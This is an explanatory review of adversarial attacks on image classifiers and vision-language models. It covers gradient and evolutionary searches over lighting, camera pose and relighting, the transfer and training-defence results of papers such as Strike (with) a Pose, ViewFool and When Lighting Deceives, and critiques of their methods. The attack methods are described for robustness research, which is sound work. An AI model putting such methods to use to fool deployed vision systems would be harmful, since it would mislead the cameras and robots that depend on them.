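On a matte surface, most of the 147 numbers have little effect. For each colour, the renderer computes

pixel = albedo × Σ (coefficient × response of the band × value of the pattern at the surface normal)

where the sum runs over all 49 patterns. The response is a fixed number for each band, which follows from the cosine in the matte formula. The table gives it relative to band 0.

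| Band | Patterns | Relative response of a matte surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.042 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.016 |

The response shrinks because a matte point gathers light from half of the sphere at once, which averages out fine detail in the light. The response is zero in bands 3 and 5 because neither part of the matte formula contributes to them. If c is the cosine of the angle between the light and the surface normal, the formula's max(0, c) equals c/2 + |c|/2. The term c/2 is a band-1 pattern. The term |c|/2 has the same value in opposite directions, so it contains only patterns from even bands, since those in odd bands change sign between opposite directions.

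Bands 0 to 2 contain nine patterns. *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* (Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, 2001) showed that these nine reproduce the light falling on a matte surface with an average error of 1%. Under any distant light, each colour of the image is therefore close to a mixture of nine fixed images, in proportions set by the light. This means the images lie close to a nine-dimensional space.

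*Nine Points of Light* reports that Basri and Jacobs reached the same number for convex objects, on which no part can cast a shadow on another. On other objects, such shadows raise the number of dimensions somewhat, but it stays fairly low.

As calculated earlier, an attacker with a single distant lamp controls only three numbers, provided that the lamp lights every visible point. Light from all around does not meet that condition, because the light from each direction reaches some points and misses others. The attacker then controls nine numbers per colour, which is still very few for an image with tens of thousands of pixels.

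Of the 147 lighting numbers, 54 therefore have no effect on a matte object, 66 have a weak effect, and 27 produce nearly all of the effect. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the random-direction formula from Fawzi and colleagues implies that an attack limited to 27 numbers needs a change about 75 times as large as an attack that can alter every pixel freely. The formula is only a rough guide for lighting, but it gives a reason to expect that lighting attacks need large changes.

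### Following the gradient to a new light

The attack starts with an object under lighting that somebody measured in a real place. It renders the object, and the network returns a probability for each label. A cost then measures how far the attack still has to go:

cost = log(probability of the correct label) − log(probability of the target label)

The attacker can leave out the target label if any wrong answer will do. Lowering the cost makes the correct label less likely and the target more likely. With C for the cost, I for the image and U for the lighting coefficients, each step applies the rule

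U ← U − γ × (∂C/∂I) × (∂I/∂U)

This is the chain rule again, with ∂C/∂I as the pixel gradient. The factor ∂I/∂U holds one image for each coefficient, showing how every pixel responds to that pattern of light, and γ is the step size. Because a matte pixel is a weighted sum of the coefficients, the response images stay the same as the light changes, but the pixel gradient must be recomputed at each step.

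Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds. They report that the method of Zeng and colleagues took 12 minutes on average.

Their main target was ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It gave "t-shirt" a probability of 86% for a rendered shirt under the original light. Under the new light, its top prediction was "miniskirt" at 28%, and "t-shirt" fell to 21%. In another case, the change of lighting shifted the prediction from "street sign" to "water tower", which had a probability of 48%.

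To fool the network from several viewpoints at once, the attack adds up the gradients from all of them and uses the sum to change the light they share. Liu and colleagues tested this on a pair of boots that the network had recognised from three viewpoints with at least 98% confidence. Under a single new light, the network classified the three views as "bottle" (15%), "cannon" (20%) and "sleeping bag" (98%). The low confidence in most of these wrong predictions suggests that the light often made the object hard to recognise, rather than making it resemble another specific object.

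The renderer's assumptions limit what we can conclude from these cases about a real room. The renderer leaves out shadows, highlights and light that bounces between objects, and it treats the light source as so distant that every point on the object receives the same light. The background is a separate picture, either a plain colour or a photograph, so the new light presumably changed only the object. A real lamp would also have changed the wall behind the object, which might have given the network information about the light.

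Liu and colleagues also chose cameras and backgrounds for which the network was right before the attack. *MAPS* (2026), which describes a dataset for testing vision models on three-dimensional scenes, automates that choice with an evolutionary search. The program tries six settings of nine scene parameters, samples new ones near the best, and repeats this up to 100 times, starting over if it gets stuck. Since it takes a search to find a rendering that the classifier gets right, some of the settings found may already be close to failure before any attack begins.

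Gradient attacks through a renderer have since become a research area of their own. The survey *RenderBender* (2024) covers changes to lighting, textures and meshes.

### Limits on light and limits on pixels

Liu and colleagues argue that pixel norms capture few real security problems, and that defences built around them may work only against unrealistic images.

To argue for limiting scene parameters instead, they compared lighting, shape and pixel attacks at the same maximum pixel change, using values of 0.12, 0.53 and 0.82 (presumably on a scale from 0 to 1). At 0.82, the pixel attack produced an unrealistic image, while the images with changed light or shape still looked natural. They judged this themselves from a few examples and did not report asking other people.

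The maximum norm also favours lighting in this comparison. New light might change a few pixels by 0.82 and most by much less, while a sign-based attack changes every pixel by 0.82. Pixel attacks also don't need such large changes, as Zeng and colleagues showed with nearly invisible ones.

Pixel norms are useful for measuring how well someone with access to an image file can hide an attack. For a camera in a warehouse or on a car, it is more useful to know which lighting conditions the network can handle, and a limit on the lighting describes those conditions directly.

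The limit still needs careful design because equal changes to different lighting patterns can affect brightness by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues allowed a change of at most 0.1. By the renderer's formula, a change of that size in the uniform pattern brightens a white surface by 0.089, but in a band-6 pattern it alters the brightness by at most 0.005. With all coefficients at their limits, some white surfaces change by more than 0.25, about eight times the limit of 8/255 in the noise attacks on 3DPure.

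The limit also depends on the choice of axes. A difference in brightness between left and right can grow by 0.1, but a difference along a diagonal can grow by 0.17, because all three band-1 coefficients contribute. Measuring each band with a Euclidean norm would remove this dependence. The update rule also doesn't prevent the light from becoming negative in some directions, which is physically impossible.

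In a test with 10,000 adversarial lights, lighting changes that followed the gradient fooled the classifier more often than random changes within the same limit of 0.1. So the network's errors depended on the pattern of light as well as the size of the change.

### Other networks and other viewpoints

An attack is more worrying if it also works on a network that the attacker never studied. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 attacks made for ResNet on four other networks. The table shows how often each network misclassified the object. The geometry attacks moved points on the object's surface without changing the lighting.

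| Attack | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 43.5% |
| Geometry | 70.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 40.1% |

Lighting attacks transferred better to all four networks, though the difference for DenseNet is small. The attacks also tended to fool a network more often if it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are the least accurate of the four, and DenseNet is the most accurate. DenseNet is also the closest to ResNet in design, so it should have been the easiest to fool if the attacks relied on quirks of that design.

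The attacks may not have caused all of the errors. Liu and colleagues selected renderings that ResNet classified correctly, and the weaker networks may have misclassified some of them under the original light. Comparing each network's errors before and after the attack would show which ones the attack caused.

The difference between lighting attacks and shape attacks was much larger when the viewpoint changed. Liu and colleagues took 500 random views of an object, all of which the network classified correctly, and used only some of them in each attack. When the attack used one view, changing the lighting fooled the network on 29.4% of the unseen views, compared with 0.6% for changing the shape. With five views, the figures rose to 64.2% and 3.6%.

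Light affects a whole scene, which may explain part of this result but probably not all of it. New light changes the shading on every side of an object, including the back. A geometry attack receives no gradient from surfaces that its cameras can't see, so it leaves them unchanged. However, five views can cover much of an object, and a dent in a matte surface is still there when the camera moves. If coverage were the only reason, the geometry attack should have done much better than 3.6%.

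The number of parameters probably matters more. Liu and colleagues gave each mesh more than 10,000 corner points, each movable along three axes, so a geometry attack can adjust over 30,000 numbers. It can produce fine shading that fools the network from one camera position but falls on different pixels from another. A lighting attack has only about 27 numbers that matter, so it can do little more than darken one side or tint another, and such coarse changes look similar from neighbouring viewpoints. Restricting the geometry attack to a few smooth bends and bulges would test this. If the attack then worked from many more viewpoints, smoothness would be the better explanation.

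The strength of the attacks could also contribute. A light dim enough to hide the object would fool the network from almost any direction, and no common unit exists for comparing the size of a lighting change with the size of a shape change. Repeating the test with random lighting changes of the same size would show how much of the 64.2% depends on the gradient.

### Daylight and familiar lighting

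Nobody can set 147 lighting numbers outdoors, so Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with a model of daylight that has only three parameters: the sun's height, its compass direction and the haziness of the air. The model converts these into the 49 spherical-harmonic coefficients, and one more application of the chain rule gives the gradient for each parameter. They found lights that fooled the classifier, but wrote that having only three parameters made this harder, and they gave no success rate.

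A gradient is hardly necessary when only the sun's height, the sun's direction and the haze can vary. With steps of 2° for the two angles and ten levels of haze, there are 45 × 180 × 10 = 81,000 skies, few enough to render them all. Doing so would show how often a network fails in ordinary daylight, which matters for a street camera even without an attacker.

Unfamiliar lighting could explain many of the failures found when the attack could change all 147 lighting numbers. ResNet-101 learned from photographs, and the attack could light a rendered object very differently from anything in them. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) avoids this problem by searching only within the range of scenes used for training. Its evolutionary search over the lighting started from images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and found an error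 in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Small changes in familiar lighting can therefore also fool a network, although the search found no error in most cases.

### Training on adversarial light

Renderings made under lights that fool a network can also serve as training examples. Liu and colleagues tried this with a small network and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version of the network on CIFAR-100 alone, one with 100 added renderings of oranges under random light, and one with 100 under adversarial light. The added renderings made up about 0.2% of the training images. The program generated new lights at each pass through the data, choosing the adversarial ones to fool the network in its current state.

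Early in training, small changes of light were enough to fool the network. Later in training, the attack needed dramatic changes, and sometimes it couldn't fool the network within its limit of 30 steps.

For the test, Liu and colleagues photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks for each kind of training.

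| Training images | Accuracy on 500 photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 alone | 4.6% |
| With oranges under random light | 40.4% |
| With oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three kinds of training gave about 77% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images.

The rise from 4.6% to 40.4% may be due in large part to training on more images of oranges. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of each class, so the renderings increased the number of orange images by a fifth, with new versions at every pass through the training data. The renderings also showed oranges against plain backgrounds, which may have resembled the laboratory setting.

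The further rise to 65.8% is better evidence for adversarial light, because both sets of renderings had these advantages. Larger lighting changes probably don't explain the rise either. The random changes of up to 0.5 per coefficient typically had a Euclidean norm of about 1.5 across the 27 coefficients that matter most. If each adversarial step had a length of 0.05, as the description suggests, 30 steps could change the lighting by at most 1.5 in total.

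Every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that labeled every image "orange" would have scored 100%. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 shows that it doesn't do this with ordinary images, but not how it would label an apple or a ball under the projector. Liu and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. A stronger version would train the network on one set of objects and test it on photographs of a different set under the same lights. This would show whether the network had learned to handle changes in lighting or had only learned more about oranges.

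## Turning the object or moving the camera around it

Lighting is easier to search than viewpoint because a matte pixel's response to each lighting coefficient stays fixed. A camera has only six numbers to adjust, three for position and three for rotation, but the pixels' response to them changes from one view to the next.

With the focal length of 500 pixel widths used earlier, a turn of 0.11° moves the centre of the picture by one pixel. A pixel beside a sharp edge can therefore change from wall to door within about a tenth of a degree, and its derivative describes how its value changes only over that small range. The derivative is zero for a pixel on a blank surface.

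Repeated patterns make the search even harder. Suppose the camera faces a fence with a picket every 10 pixels, and part of a network responds strongly when a picket lands on a particular spot. As the camera turns, that response rises and falls about once every 1.1°. A turn of 30° moves the picture by 289 pixels and passes about 29 peaks, and a search that follows the gradient stops at the nearest one. Real networks pool their responses over neighbouring positions, which smooths out some of these peaks.

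Surfaces also move in and out of view. When a mug turns far enough, its body hides the handle. No pixel then shows the handle, so the gradient contains no sign that turning the mug further would bring the handle back into view.

### Rotating and shifting a flat picture

Such a search is simplest to test on a flat photograph because it has no hidden surfaces. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated photographs by up to 30° either way and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their size. An attacker therefore had only three numbers to choose: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

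Three attacks chose the rotation and shift of each image in different ways. The gradient attack started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The third attack tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent on handwritten digits (MNIST), tiny photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10) and ImageNet.

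| Images | Unchanged | One random setting | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 random settings | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess at finding an angle and shift that fooled the network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, against the angle and the shift. They found many low peaks where a gradient search could get stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a network often lay in several separate ranges.

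Pixel attacks rarely have this problem, and gradient steps reliably find high-loss changes. One likely reason is that an attacker who can vary tens of thousands of values can usually find a way around a dip in the loss, which is often impossible with only three. The comparison is a little unfair to the gradient attack because it had only one starting point. Starting it from ten random settings would have made it at least as strong as picking the worst of those ten.

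Rotation cut the corners off some pictures, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in the frame. Grid search reduced ImageNet accuracy even more with the border, from 73.6% to 15.4%, so missing corners don't explain the errors.

Training a network to resist pixel attacks did little to protect it from rotations and shifts. On CIFAR10, the training raised accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.2%. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%. Most of that drop came from shifts, since the training lowered accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1% and barely changed accuracy under rotations alone.

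With random rotations and shifts added to the training images, accuracy under grid search reached 58.9% on CIFAR10 but only 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotation and shift settings raised the ImageNet figure to 52.8%. Taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each image raised it further to 56%.

### A school bus in every pose

Rotating a flat picture cannot reveal parts of an object that were hidden from the camera, such as the underside of a bus. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) instead used three-dimensional models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street objects. They chose the most realistic of about 100 purchased models and placed them on a plain grey background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, which recognised 83.2% of ordinary views of these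 objects.

They then rendered each object in three million random poses, one million under each of three brightness settings. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right 3.09% of the time, which is where the often-quoted figure that it misclassified 97% of poses comes from. Its accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

These percentages depend on how the poses were sampled. Only the object's centre had to stay in the frame, so other parts could fall outside, and a distant object could appear very small. The sampling also favoured some orientations over others. If the roll angle turns a vehicle about its long axis, the method places that axis within 30° of vertical in a third of the samples, compared with 13% if all orientations were equally likely.

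Size and framing can't be the whole explanation. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and found error rates of only 4% to 5%. The error rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were 47% and 48%, though many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

Small movements were often enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network recognised and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that produced a wrong label was typically about 8° to 10° for a rotation, 2 pixels for a horizontal shift and 4.5 pixels for a vertical one.

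They also compared three ways to steer the network toward a chosen wrong label, all starting from the best of 300 random poses. In the median case, following the gradients from a differentiable renderer reached the target in 32% of trials, compared with 78% for more random sampling and 92% for estimating the gradient by nudging each parameter up and down. The differentiable renderer used somewhat different lighting and distances, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but its gradients were noisy in other tests too.

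Hidden surfaces were one possible cause, so the team tried six cameras at once, hoping that a part hidden from one camera would be visible to another. With the same number of steps, the search's success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a cat.

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. The AlexNet figure is less impressive because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. The results for YOLOv3, which locates objects and was trained on a different set of photographs, are more informative. On 13 objects, YOLOv3 was right for 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognised, but for only 24.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

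### Searching for a range of bad viewpoints

A purchased 3D model may differ from the real object. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) instead built a model of each object from about 100 images, using a neural radiance field. This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, a program follows the line of sight through the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to points that are dense and unobstructed.

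The single worst viewpoint may be hard to reproduce, because nobody can hold a camera at an exact angle. Suppose a network fails across one range of angles 2° wide and another 20° wide, and a photographer can aim to within 5° either way. Aiming at the middle of the narrow range puts the camera inside it about a fifth of the time, while aiming at the middle of the wide range always does. A search for the worst viewpoint would still choose the narrow range if the loss there were even slightly higher.

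Dong and colleagues therefore searched for a probability distribution over viewpoints, a cloud with a centre and a width for each of the six camera numbers. The search maximises

average loss over the cloud + λ × entropy of the cloud

Entropy measures how spread out the cloud is, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. Without the entropy term, the cloud tends to shrink toward a single point. With λ at 0.01, the cloud's standard deviation in the camera's main rotation angle was 21.6°, compared with 4.6° when λ was 0.

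A wide cloud of viewpoints also makes an attack less likely to rely on a flaw in the radiance field, since the same flaw would have to fool the network from many directions. Averaging also helps with the jumps in loss at edges, because the average over a cloud changes smoothly as the cloud moves, even where the loss at a single viewpoint may change abruptly.

The gradient of that average doesn't require the renderer's derivatives. With L for the loss at viewpoint v and p for the cloud's probability density, it is

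gradient of the average loss = average of (L(v) × gradient of log p(v))

The program draws viewpoints, renders them, and shifts the distribution they are drawn from toward those with a high loss. It used 50 viewpoints in each of 100 steps. Computing the radiance field's derivatives instead took more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a whole image of 400 × 400 pixels, with 128 points along each line of sight.

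Dong and colleagues tested 100 synthetic objects, limiting the camera's movements to keep the objects recognisable. ResNet-50 misclassified 54.0% of images from random viewpoints within those limits and 88.8% of images from viewpoints in the cloud. When they rendered the original 3D models from the cloud's centre, the network was wrong for 91% of objects. Without the entropy term, this figure was 87%. Camera rotation contributed most to the errors, since moving the camera without turning it caused errors on only 46% of objects.

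They also photographed eight real objects with a phone, built a radiance field of each, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had found. For seven of the eight, ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the video frames. It classified a toy school bus as a "harmonica", for example. It never misclassified the eighth object, an orange, which, like the soccer balls, has no unfamiliar side.

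The attack's images became a test set called ImageNet-V. Most of 40 classifiers recognised 70% to 80% of ordinary views of the same objects, but none recognised more than 49.85% of the ImageNet-V images. Networks trained to resist pixel attacks also did poorly. These results are for the classifiers of 2022. The viewpoints came from an attack on ResNet-50, so they were not necessarily the worst ones for the other 39 classifiers.

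### Training on bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues tried expanding a network's training set to include poses that had fooled it. AlexNet's error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects used in training, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven new objects of the same kinds. They suspected that 30 objects were too few and that the network might have learned to use the grey background as a clue.

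In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) repeated the idea with 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes, keeping one object in ten for testing. Their plots of the loss showed several regions of bad viewpoints, so they replaced the single cloud with a mixture of 15 clouds. Because objects of the same class, such as different sofas, had similar bad regions, the training program could share viewpoints among them.

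The table shows the percent accuracy on the held-out objects, seen from viewpoints that the 15-cloud attack selected. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with each other.

| Images added to ordinary photographs in training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Common views of the objects | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 33.5 | 67.3 |
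| Bad views from a single cloud | 58.8 | 82.0 |
| Bad views from 15 clouds | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from searching for bad views at all. Using 15 clouds instead of one added only about a percentage point in this test, but 3 to 5 points against the single-cloud attack.

The gains were much smaller on images from other sources. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. On MIRO, which shows objects from many sides, it rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. The large gains in the table may therefore depend partly on the test and training objects being rendered in the same style. A longer version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a certified bound.

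Training ResNet-50 by searching for bad viewpoints takes around 400 hours on a graphics processor for 1,000 objects, according to *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a method that needs less computation for CLIP and similar models. They collected 4.6 million captioned images showing about 95,000 objects from many sides. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. For each object, the new method finds the five views whose lists are farthest from a weighted average for that object, and trains the model to move those lists closer to the average. It adjusts only 6.6 million added weights in a model of 151 million.

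Across four viewpoint tests, average accuracy rose by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 percentage points for three sizes of an open version of CLIP. The gain varied widely between tests. The smallest model gained 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+, a larger successor to ImageNet-V, but only 2.4 points on MIRO. The training images included the collection of 1,000 synthetic objects from the 2023 work, and ImageNet-V+ probably shows the same objects. The MIRO result is therefore a more reliable indication of how the method would perform on new objects.

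Accuracy on other kinds of unusual images fell slightly on average, by 2.6 points for the smallest model, but this average also combines gains and losses. That model's accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes fell from 61.0% to 50.3%.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of training against pixel attacks by giving LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes captions, different versions of CLIP to process its images. With ordinary CLIP, 28.4% of the larger LLaVA model's captions for ImageNet-V+ came close enough to the correct label. This fell to 10.9% and 15.9% with two versions trained to resist pixel attacks, and rose to 36.2% with the version trained on many viewpoints. On a set of ordinary photographs, the results for all four versions were within 1.3 points of one another. Resistance to pixel attacks thus came with worse recognition from unfamiliar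 viewpoints, much as it had come with worse recognition of shifted digits in 2017.

### Rare poses and ambiguous ones

How often a network has to recognise an object in an unusual pose depends on where the camera is used. Buses seldom stand on end, but they do overturn, and a robot that empties a box of mixed parts sees the parts from every side. Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and reproduced them with their 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings.

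A more serious objection is that some views are ambiguous. A bucket seen from directly below, for example, looks like a plain disc. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes views that are rare in training data from "accidental" views, which hide an object's three-dimensional shape. More training data can help with rare views, but some instability is unavoidable with accidental ones, and a good network should report low confidence on them. Inception-v3 did this to some extent, with a typical confidence of 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, though it also made many confident errors.

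People's answers can show whether a pose is too ambiguous. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and neural networks 147 renderings of 51 kinds of objects. Each person or network chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
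|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds and made almost no mistakes, so the rotated images contained enough information to choose the right label from the options. Naming an object without options would have been harder, so the test doesn't prove that every pose was clear on its own. It is even weaker evidence that people could recognise a random sample of Alcorn and colleagues' poses.

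The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected nearly half of the rotated images because EfficientNet, another classifier, had misclassified them, and took the wrong labels from its guesses. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, while people were still nearly perfect. The selection therefore accounts for some of the gap between people and networks, but far from all of it.

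With only 40 milliseconds to look, people were about as accurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. All the classifiers called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People more often failed when the outline was misleading and they needed a detail to identify the object, as with a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade.

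The same experiment suggests that classifiers had improved by then. EfficientNet, trained on far more images than Inception-v3, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues found, because they also varied the object's position and distance, but their figure comes from an older generation of networks.

### Where vision-language models stand

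In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a percentage point of human accuracy at recognising single objects in unusual poses, while other leading models were still far behind. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a poor guide to how their successors would perform. Gemini's result still shows that a general-purpose model can nearly match people at this task.

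It doesn't show how such a model performs at its worst viewpoints, since nobody had searched for poses that fooled Gemini in particular. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (*AdvDreamer Unveils*, 2024) did search for three-dimensional changes that mislead vision-language models, starting from a single photograph of each object. They found such changes for various models and reproduced them with physical objects.

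*RotBench*, published in August 2025, tests whether models can identify how far a photograph has been rotated. It uses 350 photographs, each turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The paper reports that leading models reliably identified upright and upside-down pictures but struggled to tell 90° from 270°. Asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

Rotating an object in depth gives a similar result. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting that an object had turned. On two tests of how far it had turned, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%, while people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Proprietary models did better but followed the same pattern. These low scores don't contradict Gemini's high one, because a model can recognise a chair from any side without being able to estimate the angle between two views of it.

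The weakness can affect practical tasks that compare pictures from different cameras. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether a model can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the demonstration showed the task from another viewpoint, which suggests they relied on how similar the pictures looked. Prompting GPT-5 to reason explicitly about progress only modestly improved its results across viewpoints, and such gains often came with worse results when the viewpoint stayed the same.

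## Relighting photographs shown to vision-language models

The lighting attacks described so far needed a three-dimensional model of the object, because the matte formula requires a surface normal and an albedo for every pixel. A photograph doesn't include these values, so to test how different light in ordinary photographs affects a vision-language model's output, a researcher has to estimate them or use a program that has learned from examples how pictures change with the light.

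The lack of such a program held this research back. The survey *RenderBender* lists 15 attacks using differentiable renderers that change textures, 7 that change shapes, 5 that change poses, 2 that change the lighting and 1 that changes the camera, with some attacks counted more than once. The two lighting attacks are the one by Zeng and colleagues and the 2018 attack with spherical harmonics. *RenderBender* attributes the small number of lighting attacks to a shortage of tools that can control light realistically across a whole scene, and the popularity of texture attacks to the first adversarial examples, which were flat images.

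IC-Light, a relighting model for photographs, partly fills the gap. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used it to build the Illumination Transformation Attack, which searches for light that makes CLIP mislabel a photograph. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2018.)

### Three lights with four numbers each

The attack places three lights on the photograph. Each has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a brightness and a radius, so an attacker has 12 numbers to choose. Each light is a soft round spot that fades with distance from its centre:

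light = brightness × exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × radius²))

The program adds the three spots together to make a map of light. With a radius of 50, the largest allowed, a spot has 61% of its peak brightness 50 pixels from its center, 14% at 100 pixels and 1% at 150. The spots' positions have no depth, so the attack can't represent the difference between a lamp in front of a sofa and one behind it.

IC-Light then produces a new version of the photograph to match the map. It is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, guided by the photograph and the map, until a picture remains. Each spot fades quickly, but it can alter shading far from its centre because the model redraws the entire picture.

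Light is additive, so if a camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives, a photograph taken with two lamps on equals the sum of two photographs, each taken with one of those lamps on. IC-Light's training encourages the model to follow this rule, but *AD-Relight* (2026), which describes a method for relighting advertising banners inserted into pictures, notes that the trained model does so only approximately.

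### Searching without gradients

To follow a gradient, the attack would have to apply the chain rule back through CLIP and every noise-removal step to the 12 numbers. Each step is an ordinary neural-network calculation with a derivative, so Liu, Ruan and colleagues go too far when they call IC-Light non-differentiable because of these steps. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that takes gradient steps through the same relighting model. The obstacle is more likely to be the memory and time needed to trace so many steps backwards.

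The Illumination Transformation Attack instead uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. In each round, it tests 20 relit versions of the photograph and, like the viewpoint search in ViewFool, shifts the range of settings it samples toward the ones that work best. It also adjusts how the settings vary together. For example, if brightening one light helps only when another moves left, later rounds make both changes together more often. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, or 4,000 relit versions of a single photograph.

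The search tries to maximise a score with three parts:

score = −log(probability of the correct label) − 0.1 × change in appearance − 0.01 × crowding

(The paper prints plus signs in front of both penalties, but they would then reward what they are meant to prevent.)

LPIPS measures the change in appearance by passing the original and relit pictures through a trained network and comparing their features at several layers. It follows human judgements of similarity more closely than comparing raw pixels does. The penalty should keep the search away from pictures that are almost black or completely washed out.

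The crowding penalty keeps the three lights from merging into one. For each pair of lights less than 50 apart, it adds the difference between 50 and their distance. Two lights 30 apart add 20 to the penalty, which lowers the score by 0.2, so the search moves them that close only if doing so cuts the probability of the correct label by at least 18%. As written, the formula measures distance over all four numbers, so two lights at the same position with radii of 10 and 50 count as 40 apart.

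The appearance penalty is probably weak. LPIPS values usually lie between 0 and about 1, and if that holds here, even a drastic change in appearance adds a penalty of at most about 0.1, the same as placing two lights 40 apart.

### Random light and optimised light

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the attack on 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They selected photographs that clearly showed an object from one of 30 categories. Four versions of CLIP each chose one of 80 labels for each photograph. The table shows their accuracy in percent on the original photographs, under random lights, and under the lights that the search found.

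| Model | Original | Random light | Optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |

For three of the four models, random relighting alone caused at least half of the total loss. OpenCLIP lost 26 points under random relighting and another 25 from the search. The loss under random light matters more to someone who runs a camera in a building, since it requires no attacker. But it doesn't predict accuracy in ordinary rooms, because three bright spots at random positions don't represent everyday lighting.

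It is also uncertain how much the search itself contributes. The random column presumably uses one relighting per photograph, while the search tries up to 4,000. Extra random attempts alone can cause much of the drop in accuracy, as they did when Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted photographs. Trying several thousand random lights on each photograph and keeping the worst would show how much of the drop from 71% to 46% comes from the search method and how much from the number of attempts.

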